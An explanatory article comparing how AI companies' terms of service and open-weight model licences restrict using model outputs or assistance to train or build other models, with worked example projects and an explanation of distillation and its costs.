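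Google also uses the verb "develop". The same terms cover Google Colab, an online notebook for running code that is popular with people who train models. Read literally, the terms would forbid a user to add even one line of code suggested by Gemini to a training script, because the user would be developing a model with AI-generated content. Google would probably not offer people such a tool and forbid them to use it, so "AI-generated content" more likely means content used as training data.

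Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's in another respect, because it can cover content that the user didn't generate, such as a Gemini answer that someone else obtained and posted online. Google also states that anyone who accesses its services agrees to the terms, even without signing in. So on paper, a researcher who uses Google Search but has never opened Gemini has agreed not to train a model on Gemini's answers.

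Google's restrictions on data collection are looser. The company forbids automated access that violates machine-readable instructions on its pages, such as robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should avoid. It also forbids reverse engineering its models to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information, except as the law allows.

Google originally restricted use of the service, not use of its outputs. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), last modified on 14 March 2023, barred people from using the services "to develop machine learning models or related technology". By 22 May 2024, Google's general terms for European users contained the present wording (Google, 2024). Both versions of the ban covered all models.

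### Google's rule for developers

The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibits developers from using Google's services "to develop models that compete with the Services". These services include the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a website where developers can try out prompts and build applications with Gemini. The competing-use clause doesn't cover models that don't compete with these services.

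Google's rules about training models on Gemini's answers therefore differ between the app and AI Studio. The developer terms, which cover AI Studio, are more permissive.

Google's definition of competition is also unusual because it compares a model with a developer service. A model that works only inside a consumer app, where developers can't call it, arguably doesn't compete with an API. Google would probably reply that its services include the underlying Gemini models.

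Developers also may not reverse engineer the services or "extract or replicate" any part of them, and Google counts its models and the data behind them as parts. "Replicate" could cover a model trained to imitate Gemini's answers, even one that doesn't compete with anyone. But Google's example is a model's parameters, which suggests it had the internal parts of Gemini in mind. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) applied the ban only to the underlying models, but by 20 May 2025 Google had widened it to any component, including data.

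Two features have much stricter rules. Grounding with Google Search lets Gemini draw on search results, and developers may not "train on, or otherwise learn from" the grounded answers. With Grounding with Google Maps, they may not train on the Maps data in an answer. Neither ban is limited to competing models, so a developer who uses Gemini to label company names for a harmless classifier would need to leave search grounding off, even though it might well make the labels more accurate.

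Google's terms also refer to a tuning feature, which adapts a Google model to a customer's examples. Google uses the uploaded examples only for tuning and deletes them when the customer deletes the tuned model. The terms have no equivalent of OpenAI's Permitted Exception, so they don't expressly allow a developer to build a competing classifier, even for in-house use.

Under its terms, Google uses prompts and responses from the free tier to develop its machine-learning technologies, but not those from the paid tier. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, it does not use those from either tier.

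### Google Cloud

Many large businesses buy Gemini through Google Cloud, which has its own contract. In May 2023, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which cover products still in testing, barred customers from using generated output to develop models that compete with Google Cloud Platform. By September, Google Cloud had widened the ban to models that compete with any service or software in the customer's agreement.

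Google Cloud had removed that line from the preview terms by 4 December 2023, but it may have moved the restriction to its Service Specific Terms for generative AI, which also cover preview products. Customers would need to check those terms before training a model that might compete.

Under Google's 2026 preview terms, customers need Google's written permission to use preview products for anything other than evaluation and testing, or to disclose the outputs to third parties. Google Cloud exempts a list of models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Researchers who published a dataset of outputs from a non-exempt preview product without permission would break the terms, even if nobody trained on it.

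Google Cloud lets customers tune its models but keeps ownership of the result. Under a 2024 copy of its AI terms on the Japanese site Zenn, *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, the customer has exclusive use of a tuned model, even after the contract ends, but Google holds all intellectual property rights in it. If the service lets a customer export the model, Google licenses it as software.

### What changed in 2026

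Neither OpenAI nor Google changed its main ban in the contracts for ChatGPT, the Gemini app or the Gemini API during 2026. OpenAI's January consumer terms kept the 2024 wording. In May, ConductAtlas reported only one change to OpenAI's business contract, the removal of two words from the page header, and on 21 October it found that the contract still had its January date. Google's July revision did not change its output-training clause. The March terms for the Gemini API kept the 2024 ban on competing models, and ConductAtlas found those terms still in place on 21 October.

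Sometime between May 2025 and March 2026, Google added a sentence to the Gemini API terms that limits the API and AI Studio to developers working "for professional or business purposes, not for consumer use". Hobbyists may therefore no longer qualify for these terms, which are more generous than the Gemini app's. The app's terms forbid them to train any model on its answers.

### Banning rival models and banning rival products

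Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build a competing product or service, and a product can compete without containing a new model. Suppose a start-up builds a programming assistant around an existing open-weight model and uses an AI service to write the interface code. If that service is Claude, the start-up has probably breached Anthropic's terms, because the assistant competes with Claude Code. If the service is OpenAI's or the Gemini API, the main clause in that provider's terms doesn't apply, because the start-up hasn't developed a model.

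Far more companies build software on existing models than train large models of their own, so for most of them a ban on rival products is the greater risk, particularly as the AI companies keep adding products. Other OpenAI and Google terms can still limit businesses built on their models. For example, OpenAI doesn't allow customers to resell access to their accounts.

### Restricting outputs and restricting access

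The Gemini API terms, like Anthropic's commercial terms, forbid using the service to develop a competing model, while OpenAI's contract forbids using outputs to develop one. If a company collects support transcripts and only later decides to train a rival chatbot on them, it can argue under Google's or Anthropic's terms that it wasn't developing a competitor when it used the service. That argument fails under OpenAI's contract, because the company is using outputs to develop a competitor, whatever it intended when it collected them.

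The two kinds of ban also differ when customers train on answers that somebody else collected. An access ban doesn't apply, because the customers haven't used the service for that work. An output ban may apply, depending on how the company defines its outputs. Google's clause for the Gemini app is broad enough to cover answers collected by other people, while OpenAI's definition of "Output" seems to exclude them.

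For engineering help, a ban on using outputs to "develop" a model covers almost everything that a ban on access would, because code, advice and test scores are all outputs. Whether a clause says "develop" or "train" matters more than whether it restricts outputs or access. Anthropic relied on its competing-use clause in June when it restricted help with pretraining pipelines. OpenAI's clause mentions only outputs, but it could still justify a similar restriction on rival developers, because a rival that runs code written by ChatGPT in its pipeline is using an output to develop a competing model.

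## What other providers and open-weight licences allow

SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to AI models, and some of their rules are stricter than those of OpenAI and Google. SpaceX, which now owns the Grok models, forbids business customers from training any model on outputs unless their order permits it. Microsoft forbids individuals from using its AI services to create any AI technology. Licences for open-weight models vary more. Some ban training other language models on the outputs, while others place no limits on outputs.

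| Provider and users | Date | What the ban restricts | What it covers | Exception in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, businesses | Updated 27 October 2026 | Training on outputs | All AI systems | Permission in an order form |
| SpaceX, all users | Effective 14 August 2026 | Development using the service or its outputs | Competing products; unclear whether all models | None |
| Microsoft, businesses | In force in August 2026 | Generating training data | Models that work much like a Microsoft AI service | Separate terms for some models |
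| Microsoft, individuals | Effective 30 September 2025 | Use of the services or their data | All AI technology | None |

### Grok under SpaceX

Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Customers now contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI). People who use Grok inside the social network X agree to X's terms instead, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service - Consumer* (2026).

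Section 3.2 of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service - Enterprise* (2026) bars businesses from using outputs to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless an order form expressly permits it. The ban applies whether or not the trained system competes with SpaceXSI's own. For example, a shop would break the contract if it had Grok label its customers' reviews and then trained a small classifier on the labels.

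An order form records what the customer is buying, and an online purchase confirmation counts as one. A large company can try to get permission for training written into it, but a developer who signs up on the website gets a standard confirmation and probably can't. Still, SpaceXSI specifies where the permission has to appear, which Anthropic doesn't.

Businesses also may not let third parties train on the outputs. A laboratory that published Grok's answers as a training dataset would probably breach this rule even if it never trained a model itself.

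SpaceXSI rewrote these restrictions during 2026. Under xAI's enterprise terms of 12 May 2026, customers could not train their own or their providers' models on outputs, or use Grok to help develop any product "similar to or competitive with" xAI's services. SpaceXSI has since widened the training ban to all AI systems and added the exception for order forms. Its general restrictions no longer mention similar products or benchmarking. xAI's May terms had prohibited benchmarking, which researchers need in order to compare models.

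The rule on competition is now in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which binds both individuals and businesses. It forbids using the service or its outputs, directly or indirectly, to develop "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI". It is unclear whether "that compete" applies to "machine learning models" as well as to products and services. If it doesn't, nobody may use Grok to help develop any machine-learning model.

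xAI's consumer terms of 10 April 2026 were clearer, because they referred to "models or services that compete with xAI". The word "any" in the newer text makes the broad reading easier, since it seems to start a separate item. But SpaceXSI sells Grok to programmers, many of whom work on machine learning, and it is hard to believe that it wants to ban all of that work.

The ambiguity matters mainly for engineering help. For training on outputs, the *Acceptable Use Policy* separately bans "distilling model data or Outputs", without mentioning competition. If SpaceXSI uses "distilling" in the usual sense, the ban covers even an individual training a leaf classifier on Grok's answers.

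In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI described its terms as similar to xAI's. Both companies restrict rivals, but OpenAI lets customers train models that don't compete with it, while xAI's business contract had already prohibited that in May.

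### Microsoft's two rules

Microsoft gives businesses more freedom. Its licence terms for online services forbid them from generating outputs "for the express purpose of creating synthetic training data" for models with "substantially similar functionality to a Microsoft AI service". Synthetic training data is material that one model generates to train another.

The customer's purpose when generating the outputs is decisive. A company that collects support transcripts and only later decides to train a chatbot on them therefore has much the same defence as under Google's developer terms.

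Microsoft's clause depends on how similar the two models' functions are and doesn't mention competition. A hospital that trained a translation model for its own staff might breach it because Microsoft also offers translation, even if the hospital never sold the model. Microsoft has so many AI services that the clause could cover fairly ordinary models. It is also unclear how much similarity is "substantial".

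Help with engineering falls outside the clause, because debugging a training script doesn't create training data. But Microsoft's acceptable use policy forbids using any of its online services "to replicate product functionality", and doesn't specify whose product. A start-up that used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to code a rival spreadsheet program would have reason to worry about this.

Microsoft's training clause has two exceptions. Customers may use outputs as an input to "dynamic AI models or systems", a term Microsoft doesn't explain. It probably means passing one model's answer to another while both are running, as AI agents often do, which doesn't change either model's parameters. Customers may also do any training that Microsoft expressly permits in its separate terms for Azure Direct Models. These are a group of models in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications.

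Other companies' models on Microsoft's platforms may come with their own restrictions. Microsoft's *Model specific terms* bar customers from using models from Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, to create synthetic training data for models with substantially similar functionality. The wording is close to Microsoft's own restriction, but here similarity is judged against Black Forest Labs' models.

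Individuals face a much broader ban. The Microsoft Services Agreement (Microsoft, 2025) forbids them to use Microsoft's AI services, or data from those services, "to create, train, or improve (directly or indirectly) any AI technology". This goes further than Google's rule for the Gemini app because it restricts use of the service as well as its outputs. Read literally, it bars a student from asking Copilot to explain an error in a machine-learning assignment.

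Microsoft puts its ban on creating AI technology under the heading "Limits on use of data from the AI Services", which suggests that the ban is aimed mainly at people who collect answers for training. But the heading doesn't exempt someone who wants to train a harmless classifier on those answers. The preceding clause bans scraping "unless explicitly permitted", while the ban on creating AI technology has no such exception.

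An earlier version restricted only using the services to create, train or improve "any other AI service", as VentureBeat's *Microsoft changes services agreement to add restrictions for AI offerings* shows. The newer wording also covers AI technology that is hardly a service, such as a classifier that a botanist keeps on her own laptop.

### Amazon and models bought through a reseller

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells its own Nova models and those of other companies through a platform called Bedrock. Customers who buy Claude there must still follow Anthropic's rules. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out the model makers' terms, and Anthropic's repeat the competing-use clause from its commercial terms.

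Resellers may use older versions of a developer's terms, so two businesses can use the same Claude model under different clauses. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, reviewed the terms of AI tools. It reported in *Generative tooling terms reviewed* that the terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI platform were dated March 2024. The foundation advised people to check the version they see when they sign up.

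AWS appears to have its own competing-use rule for Bedrock. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Using Bedrock Outputs to Train Competing AI Models* describes a ban on using outputs to build a competing AI service or foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). The description is a paraphrase, so AWS's actual clause may be narrower or broader.

The wording is certain for a few other AWS services. In the May 2026 version of its service terms, AWS forbids customers from using Clean Rooms ML, a machine-learning service for companies that want to combine their data, to "develop or improve a similar or competing product or service". It uses nearly the same sentence for a service that identifies people by their palms. The word "similar" makes the clause broader than a ban on competing products, because a company's internal tool can be similar to an AWS service without taking customers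 from it.

Amazon's consumer terms seem broader still. According to ConductAtlas, they forbid people to use AI-generated content from Amazon's services to develop or improve large language models or related machine-learning technology, even ones that don't compete with Amazon. If so, Amazon, like Google and Microsoft, restricts consumers more than businesses.

### How a licence differs from a service contract

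A hosted provider runs the model on its own computers. Customers need its permission to send requests, and it can usually inspect those requests and close accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own machines, where the developer can't see the requests or cut off access. The licence lets them copy, modify and share the model's weights, or parameters, and its conditions usually still apply when they pass the weights on.

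A model's outputs are separate from its weights. An open-weight licence leaves people free to train other models on the outputs unless it restricts their use. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which many AI developers use, were written for ordinary software and have no rule on model outputs.

A licence also applies to a particular release. A hosted provider can change its terms for all customers at once, but a developer that chooses a new licence for its next model normally leaves the old model under its existing licence.

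Some developers also restrict how their models may be used. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that Meta included an acceptable use policy in its licence for Llama 2. A model that is free to download can therefore still have a list of prohibited uses, much like a hosted service.

### Llama's ban and what replaced it

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024. Its licences for both barred people from using the models or their outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama and its derivatives. The ban applied even to a university's small research model that competed with nobody, but it didn't cover classifiers that weren't language models.

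Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers could then train other models on Llama's outputs. They had to begin a new model's name with "Llama" only if they distributed it or made it available. The naming rule is a drawback for a rival, since every mention of its product would advertise Meta's.

The change did not alter the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3. A researcher who finds Llama outputs online therefore needs to know which version generated them, but old datasets often don't record this.

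### Grok 2 and Grokipedia

xAI took a position close to Meta's original one. AboutCode, a project that catalogues software licences, reproduces a 2025 xAI licence, apparently the one for the Grok 2 weights. It forbids using the model or its outputs to "train, create, or improve any foundational, large language, or general-purpose AI models". People may still modify and fine-tune xAI's own models.

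The Grok 2 licence allows research, but a doctoral student who distils Grok 2 into a small language model breaches it even if nobody else uses the result. Training a review classifier on Grok 2's labels seems to be allowed, because a classifier is not a general-purpose model.

Commercial users must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which contains the newer ban on distilling outputs. That ban probably doesn't apply to companies that run Grok 2 on their own computers, because SpaceXSI defines "Output" as what its service returns, and these companies aren't using the service. xAI can also revoke the licence, so people who build on Grok 2 have less security than they would under most open-source licences.

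SpaceXSI's consumer terms apply the Grok 2 licence to articles in Grokipedia, its AI-written online encyclopedia. If the wording hasn't changed since 2025, people are not allowed to use those articles to train a general language model. Some of the content may also be available under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse with credit if any adapted version carries the same licence.

### Licences that allow distillation

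The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025 and said explicitly that people could distil it to train other language models. The licence already did not restrict the use of outputs, so the statement mainly removed doubt.

DeepSeek also published several smaller models, made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. These models contain modified Qwen or Llama weights, so a developer who is free to train on R1's answers may still have to follow the original licences for those weights.

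Alibaba's first Qwen licence, from 2023, had a ban on training other models on Qwen's outputs, much like the one in Llama 2's licence. In April 2025, Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which has no such ban. That July, two other Chinese developers also chose licences without one. Z.ai used the MIT licence for GLM-4.5, and Moonshot used a modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 that requires very large commercial services to display the model's name.

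OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025. A start-up can therefore run gpt-oss on its own computers and train a competing chatbot on the answers, although OpenAI's terms forbid doing this with ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI loses little by allowing it with gpt-oss, because those models were weaker than its best hosted ones and anyone can already copy the weights.

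### The same model on someone else's computers

These licences don't set the rules for a developer's own chatbot or API, so people who use a hosted version also have to check its service terms. When DeepSeek released R1, it matched its API terms to the model's licence by letting customers use API answers for fine-tuning and distillation.

SpaceXSI's rules depend on how a business gets the model's output. A business that runs Grok 2 itself can apparently train a classifier on the labels the model produces, but one that gets its labels from SpaceXSI's API needs permission in an order form.

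A company may also host models that it did not develop. Microsoft does this in its Azure Machine Learning catalogue, where the licence that comes with each of these models sets the rules. Customers on the same platform can therefore have different rights, depending on whether they pick an MIT-licensed model or one whose licence bans training.

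## The same five uses under each provider's rules

The differences in wording are easier to judge on concrete projects, so the table gives a verdict on five possible uses of a language model under each provider's rules for API customers. For Grok, these are SpaceXSI's enterprise terms and acceptable use policy. The last column covers MIT-licensed models that people run on their own computers, such as DeepSeek's R1.

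| Project | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI | MIT licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A doctoral student fine-tunes an open-weight model on 50,000 chatbot answers and publishes the weights | Needs approval | Forbidden* | Forbidden* | Needs approval | Allowed |
| 2. A company trains an internal classifier for support tickets on labels that the model wrote | Needs approval* | Allowed | Allowed* | Needs approval | Allowed |
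| 3. A start-up sells a coding agent that runs on the model | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| 4. An open-model team has the model write its pretraining code but trains on none of its answers | Needs approval* | Forbidden* | Forbidden* | Forbidden* | Allowed |
| 5. A researcher uses the model's scores as the reward signal for an open model | Needs approval* | Forbidden* | Forbidden* | Needs approval* | Allowed |

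"Needs approval" means the provider bans the project but mentions permission in its rules. An asterisk marks a verdict based on an interpretation that a lawyer could reasonably dispute. The table assumes the student, the open-model team and the researcher are all working on general-purpose chat models. A specialised model would often get a milder verdict.

### The student's chat model

Copying 50,000 answers by hand would take more than 800 hours at one a minute, so the student will want a script. Anthropic and OpenAI both bar individuals from automating their chat apps, so running the script on a personal subscription would breach their terms before any training began.

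Under Anthropic's usage policy, the student needs prior authorization regardless of the number of answers. The commercial terms' ban on building competitors also applies if the model competes with Claude. Anthropic's help article lists general-purpose chatbots as prohibited, so Anthropic would probably refuse the student's request.

OpenAI and Google forbid the project only if the model competes with theirs. Neither company makes an exception for research, and a free research model can still compete because people may use it instead of paying for an API. If the student kept the model on a university computer and only wrote a thesis about it, both companies would find it much harder to argue that it competed with their models.

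OpenAI's ban doesn't seem to cover a dataset that other people collected from ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't count responses "requested by and generated for other users" as the customer's own output.

Anthropic's usage policy is less clear for a student who also has a Claude account, because it refers to "outputs" without specifying whose. But the list of prohibitions begins with "using our products or services to", which suggests that Anthropic means answers people get from Claude themselves. If the policy covered anyone's outputs, it would cause trouble for almost everyone who trains on public data. A user of the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that OpenAI then couldn't train on a code repository that someone had written with Claude.

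The student might also want to publish the 50,000 answers. Anthropic forbids customers from supporting a third party's attempt to build a competitor, and Hacker News users disagreed about whether publishing answers counts as support. One argued that it doesn't, as long as the publisher doesn't encourage or help anyone to train on them.

These opinions are anonymous, but the wording of the commercial terms partly supports the lenient one. Anthropic bans supporting others who access Claude to build a competitor, and someone who downloads a dataset doesn't access Claude. But in the help article, Anthropic describes the ban more broadly, as covering support for anyone who trains a competing model on outputs. A student who published the answers with a note inviting people to train chatbots on them would be taking a risk.

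SpaceXSI requires permission in an order form. Its acceptable use policy separately bans distillation, so a careful student would want permission that covers both documents.

With R1, the student doesn't need permission. Its MIT licence, as quoted by a Hacker News user, lets people "deal in the Software without restriction". The student still has to follow the licence of whichever open-weight model they fine-tune.

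### The support-ticket classifier

A classifier that sorts a company's own support tickets doesn't compete with any AI provider in the ordinary sense, so this use shows which providers restrict all training and which restrict only competing models.

OpenAI allows it because the classifier doesn't compete, and even if it did, the Permitted Exception covers classifiers that stay inside the company. The exception is also fairly secure, because OpenAI's agreement takes precedence over its usage policies. If OpenAI added a broad training ban to those policies, the exception would still apply.

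Google has no such exception, so the company's only argument would be that its classifier doesn't compete with the Gemini API. That should be enough for a tool that only sorts tickets.

Anthropic's usage policy requires permission, but its help article may already give it, since sorting tickets is a form of content categorisation. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes in the November policy clarify existing rules, so it is less likely that Anthropic meant to withdraw what the article allows.

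The help article hasn't settled how others read the rules. Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024), a practitioner's guide to AI contracts, has an entry headed "Train Competing AI", which says that readers can't use Claude's outputs to train machine-learning models or build competing services. That text fits the broad reading, although the heading fits the narrow one. A company that depends on its classifier should probably get Anthropic to confirm by email that the company may train it.

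The company could avoid the question by having Claude sort every ticket. Anthropic expressly lets customers use outputs to analyse and structure their data and to improve internal workflows. The output-training clause doesn't apply because the company isn't training a model, but it has to keep paying for each ticket Claude sorts.

Under SpaceXSI's contract, the company needs permission in its order form, however harmless the classifier is.

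### The coding agent

The start-up sells a product that sends programming tasks to the provider's model, but it doesn't train any models. The provider may sell a similar product. Whether its rules allow the start-up's product depends on whether they ban rival products or only rival models.

In section A.1 of its commercial terms, Anthropic lets customers use Claude "to power products and services" that they offer to their own customers, which is what this start-up does. But in section D.4, it forbids them to access Claude to build a competing product, and a coding agent competes with Claude Code. A.1 is subject to the rest of the terms, so D.4 takes precedence if the two conflict.

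The start-up could argue that A.1 and D.4 don't conflict, because the first concerns running a product and the second concerns building one. That distinction is weak, since nobody can develop such an agent without sending test requests to Claude.

Its better argument is commercial. Anthropic earns money from every task when an agent runs on Claude, but may lose customers and get nothing in return if a start-up uses Claude to write an assistant that runs on another company's model. It would be odd for Anthropic to sell an API for building products and forbid one of its most obvious uses. But the text allows Anthropic to forbid it, and a start-up that depends on Claude would be unwise to ignore that.

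Terms.Law lists building products as permitted for API customers and, separately, building competing services as prohibited for users. Like the contract, it leaves unclear whether a product that fits both descriptions is allowed.

The start-up also must not resell Claude. An app that does little more than pass prompts to Claude looks like resale, while an agent that plans changes, runs tests and manages files adds many functions of its own. In its current usage policy, Anthropic prohibits services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions", so the start-up can't save money by running its agent on a Pro plan.

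OpenAI's rule is simpler. It lets customers build its API into applications they offer to the public, and its main ban covers only models, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI also sells coding tools.

But OpenAI makes the start-up responsible for what people do through the agent. If a user had the agent write training code for a rival to OpenAI's models, the start-up might be in breach, so it should repeat OpenAI's ban in its own terms. Even if the contract permits the start-up's use, OpenAI might stop supplying its models, as it decided to do with Cursor after SpaceX bought that company.

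Google's ban also covers only models, so the start-up may sell its agent. SpaceXSI, like Anthropic, bans competing products. Because SpaceX owns Cursor, SpaceXSI's policy, read literally, forbids the agent. But SpaceXSI also sells an API to developers, so the commercial argument applies here too.

If the start-up later trained its own coding model on the agent's logs, the output-training clauses would then apply. The new model would also compete with the provider's more directly than the agent did.

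### The pretraining code

The open-model team uses the provider's model for programming and doesn't train on any of its answers, so the team's position depends on whether the provider restricts engineering help.

Anthropic's usage policy probably doesn't apply to code, but its commercial terms do, because they forbid accessing Claude to build a competing product, whatever kind of help Claude gives. A team therefore needs approval to build a general-purpose chat model, but not a weather model.

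OpenAI's ban covers the project if writing training software counts as using output "to develop" a model, and the ordinary meaning of "develop" suggests that it does.

The team could counter that "develop" in the ban refers only to using outputs as training data. In the Permitted Exception, OpenAI refers to using outputs to "develop" classifiers and to "fine tune or customize" its own models, and it seems to mean training data in both cases.

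Google restricts use of the service, so the team can't make that argument about the Gemini API and could only claim that its model doesn't compete.

SpaceXSI's order-form exception doesn't help the team, because it applies to the ban on training with outputs, and the team isn't training with outputs. The ban on developing competing models is in the acceptable use policy and has no exception.

None of these bans exempts small uses. On paper, they apply equally to a team that asks for one function in a training script and a team that asks for the whole pipeline. Anthropic also holds users responsible for what their agents do, so a team can't blame an agent that wrote the code with little supervision.

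Anthropic's frontier-development safeguard can also flag this kind of work. The weather-model team might have a question about distributed training blocked even though its project is allowed. Anthropic says in its usage policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Conversely, a rival that gets a full answer from Claude may still be breaching the commercial terms.

### Scores as a reward signal

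In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the answers that earn a high reward more likely. Suppose the researcher has the open model write several answers to each question, asks Claude or ChatGPT to score them from one to ten, and uses the scores as the reward. The open model then learns from the provider's model's scores without training on any text it wrote.

Even so, the scores are outputs, because Anthropic's commercial terms define outputs as "responses generated by the Services", which includes a single number. The researcher is using the scores to train a model, which requires permission under Anthropic's usage policy.

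The researcher could fairly argue that Anthropic's examples, model scraping and distillation, suggest copying, while a score doesn't show how Claude would have answered. But these are only examples, and the scores do pass on Claude's judgement of what makes a good answer, which may be the part of Claude that the researcher most wants.

The help article prohibits using outputs as "training targets", but this adds little here because the open model learns to earn a high score rather than reproduce it.

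OpenAI and Google forbid the project if the open model competes with theirs. Both would probably allow the researcher to train a model that only solves geometry problems, but Anthropic and SpaceXSI would still require permission.

The researcher might try to use OpenAI's exception for classifiers to get round the ban, but OpenAI would probably have the better argument. The researcher would train a small in-house model to predict OpenAI's scores, then use that model to supply the reward. A model that scores answers is arguably "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", and the researcher wouldn't distribute it. But its real purpose is to train a chatbot, and OpenAI could reply that the researcher was still using its outputs, indirectly, to develop a competitor.

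A milder version of the project shows the difference between "train" and "develop". Researchers save many copies of a model during training and have to choose which one to release. If they use Claude's scores only to make that choice, they haven't trained the model on the scores, so Anthropic's usage policy probably doesn't apply. Anthropic could still rely on the competing-use clause in its commercial terms. Using scores this way does count as developing the model, so OpenAI's ban would apply if the scores came from an OpenAI model and the researchers' model competes with OpenAI.

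### Where Anthropic ranks

For business customers who develop AI, Anthropic's rules are stricter than OpenAI's and Google's and slightly looser than SpaceXSI's.

Anthropic's rules are the second broadest, after SpaceXSI's. Both companies restrict all training on outputs and ban competing products. SpaceXSI's policy may also forbid using Grok to help develop any machine-learning model. The main clauses of OpenAI's and Google's rules restrict only competing models.

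The order is different for individuals. Microsoft's consumer ban is the broadest of those covered here, and OpenAI's is the narrowest.

OpenAI's exceptions offer the strongest protection because they are in its contract. Anthropic's help article is more generous in one way, since it lists summarisation tools, which OpenAI's exception for classifiers doesn't cover because they generate text. But the article isn't part of Anthropic's contract.

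SpaceXSI has the clearest approval route, the order form, while Anthropic doesn't explain how to get approval. OpenAI's ban doesn't mention approval, but its order forms take priority over every other document in the contract. A large customer could therefore have permission written into its order form, which would override the ban. On paper, this is firmer than anything Anthropic offers, but a student paying by credit card couldn't get permission from either company.

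The providers are harder to rank on clarity. Terms.Law gives Anthropic's terms 72 points for fairness, against 55 for OpenAI's and 48 for Google's, and finds Anthropic's usage policies more precisely defined than those of several competitors. But it scores privacy, ownership of outputs, transparency, liability and disputes, so the total is of little use to model developers. Anthropic's total also can't be the average of its five category scores, because the highest of those is 68.

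Anthropic's rules about training are less clear than OpenAI's. An OpenAI customer can find out whether it may train a ticket classifier by reading one clause and one definition, while a Claude customer has to reconcile a contract, a policy and a help article. Anthropic could remove most of this confusion by moving the article's list of permitted tools into the usage policy.

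## Why providers restrict training on outputs

A developer can train a capable model much more cheaply by using a better model's outputs, so every provider has a commercial reason to restrict the use of its outputs. Anthropic also gives a safety reason for its restrictions, arguing that copied models lose the original's protections. This argument supports a ban on copying Claude far better than it supports a ban on building rival products or training small classifiers.

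### How distillation works

Suppose a start-up wants a small model that solves maths problems almost as well as a large hosted one. It can distil the large model in four steps:

1. It collects prompts, in this case several thousand maths problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the working.
3. It filters the answers, discarding any that are wrong or repetitive. It can check maths against known solutions and run code against tests, but essays need a person or another model to judge them.
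4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

The student learns each answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and training adjusts its parameters so that the teacher's token becomes more likely. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

text loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and q(yₜ) is the probability the student assigned to it given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The sum covers every position in the answer. With natural logarithms, a teacher's token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the student gave it 0.9.

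A student can learn more from each position if it also sees the probabilities that the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. The loss then covers every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probability pₜ(v):

probability loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

Suppose the teacher has written "The film was" and gives "good" a 60% probability of coming next and "great" 30%. A saved answer contains only one of these words, so training on the text pushes the student towards that word alone. If the student trains on the probabilities instead, it learns from this one example that both words were reasonable. It can also learn this from text if the start-up samples many answers without filtering them, because "great" will appear in about three out of ten, but this takes more data.

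API customers can usually train only on text, because that is what hosted providers return. Some APIs have also returned probabilities, but only for a few of the most likely tokens, and a modern model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher model on their own computers can see the probability of every token.

### What the teacher's answers cost

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June 2026, according to the blogger mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. At that price, a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer cost 10.5 cents together. A dataset of 50,000 such answers, the same number as the doctoral student's in the earlier comparison, would cost $5,250. Requesting four answers to each prompt and keeping the best would raise the cost to $21,000.

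Paying experts $50 an hour to write the same 50,000 answers would cost $1.25 million if each answer took half an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the prompts, checking the answers or training the student model.

A customer who trains a model on a provider's outputs pays for those outputs but not for the research, failed experiments and computing that produced the provider's model. The provider has to recover those costs from its own customers, so a rival without them can charge less.

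### How much a student gains

Early results looked very good. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's smallest LLaMA model, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model for less than $500. In a blind comparison by the student authors, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and the OpenAI model's won 89 times.

Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed later that year why such comparisons misled people. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on tasks that resembled their training data. They had copied ChatGPT's confident style but not much of its ability. Starting from a stronger base model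 helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's output.

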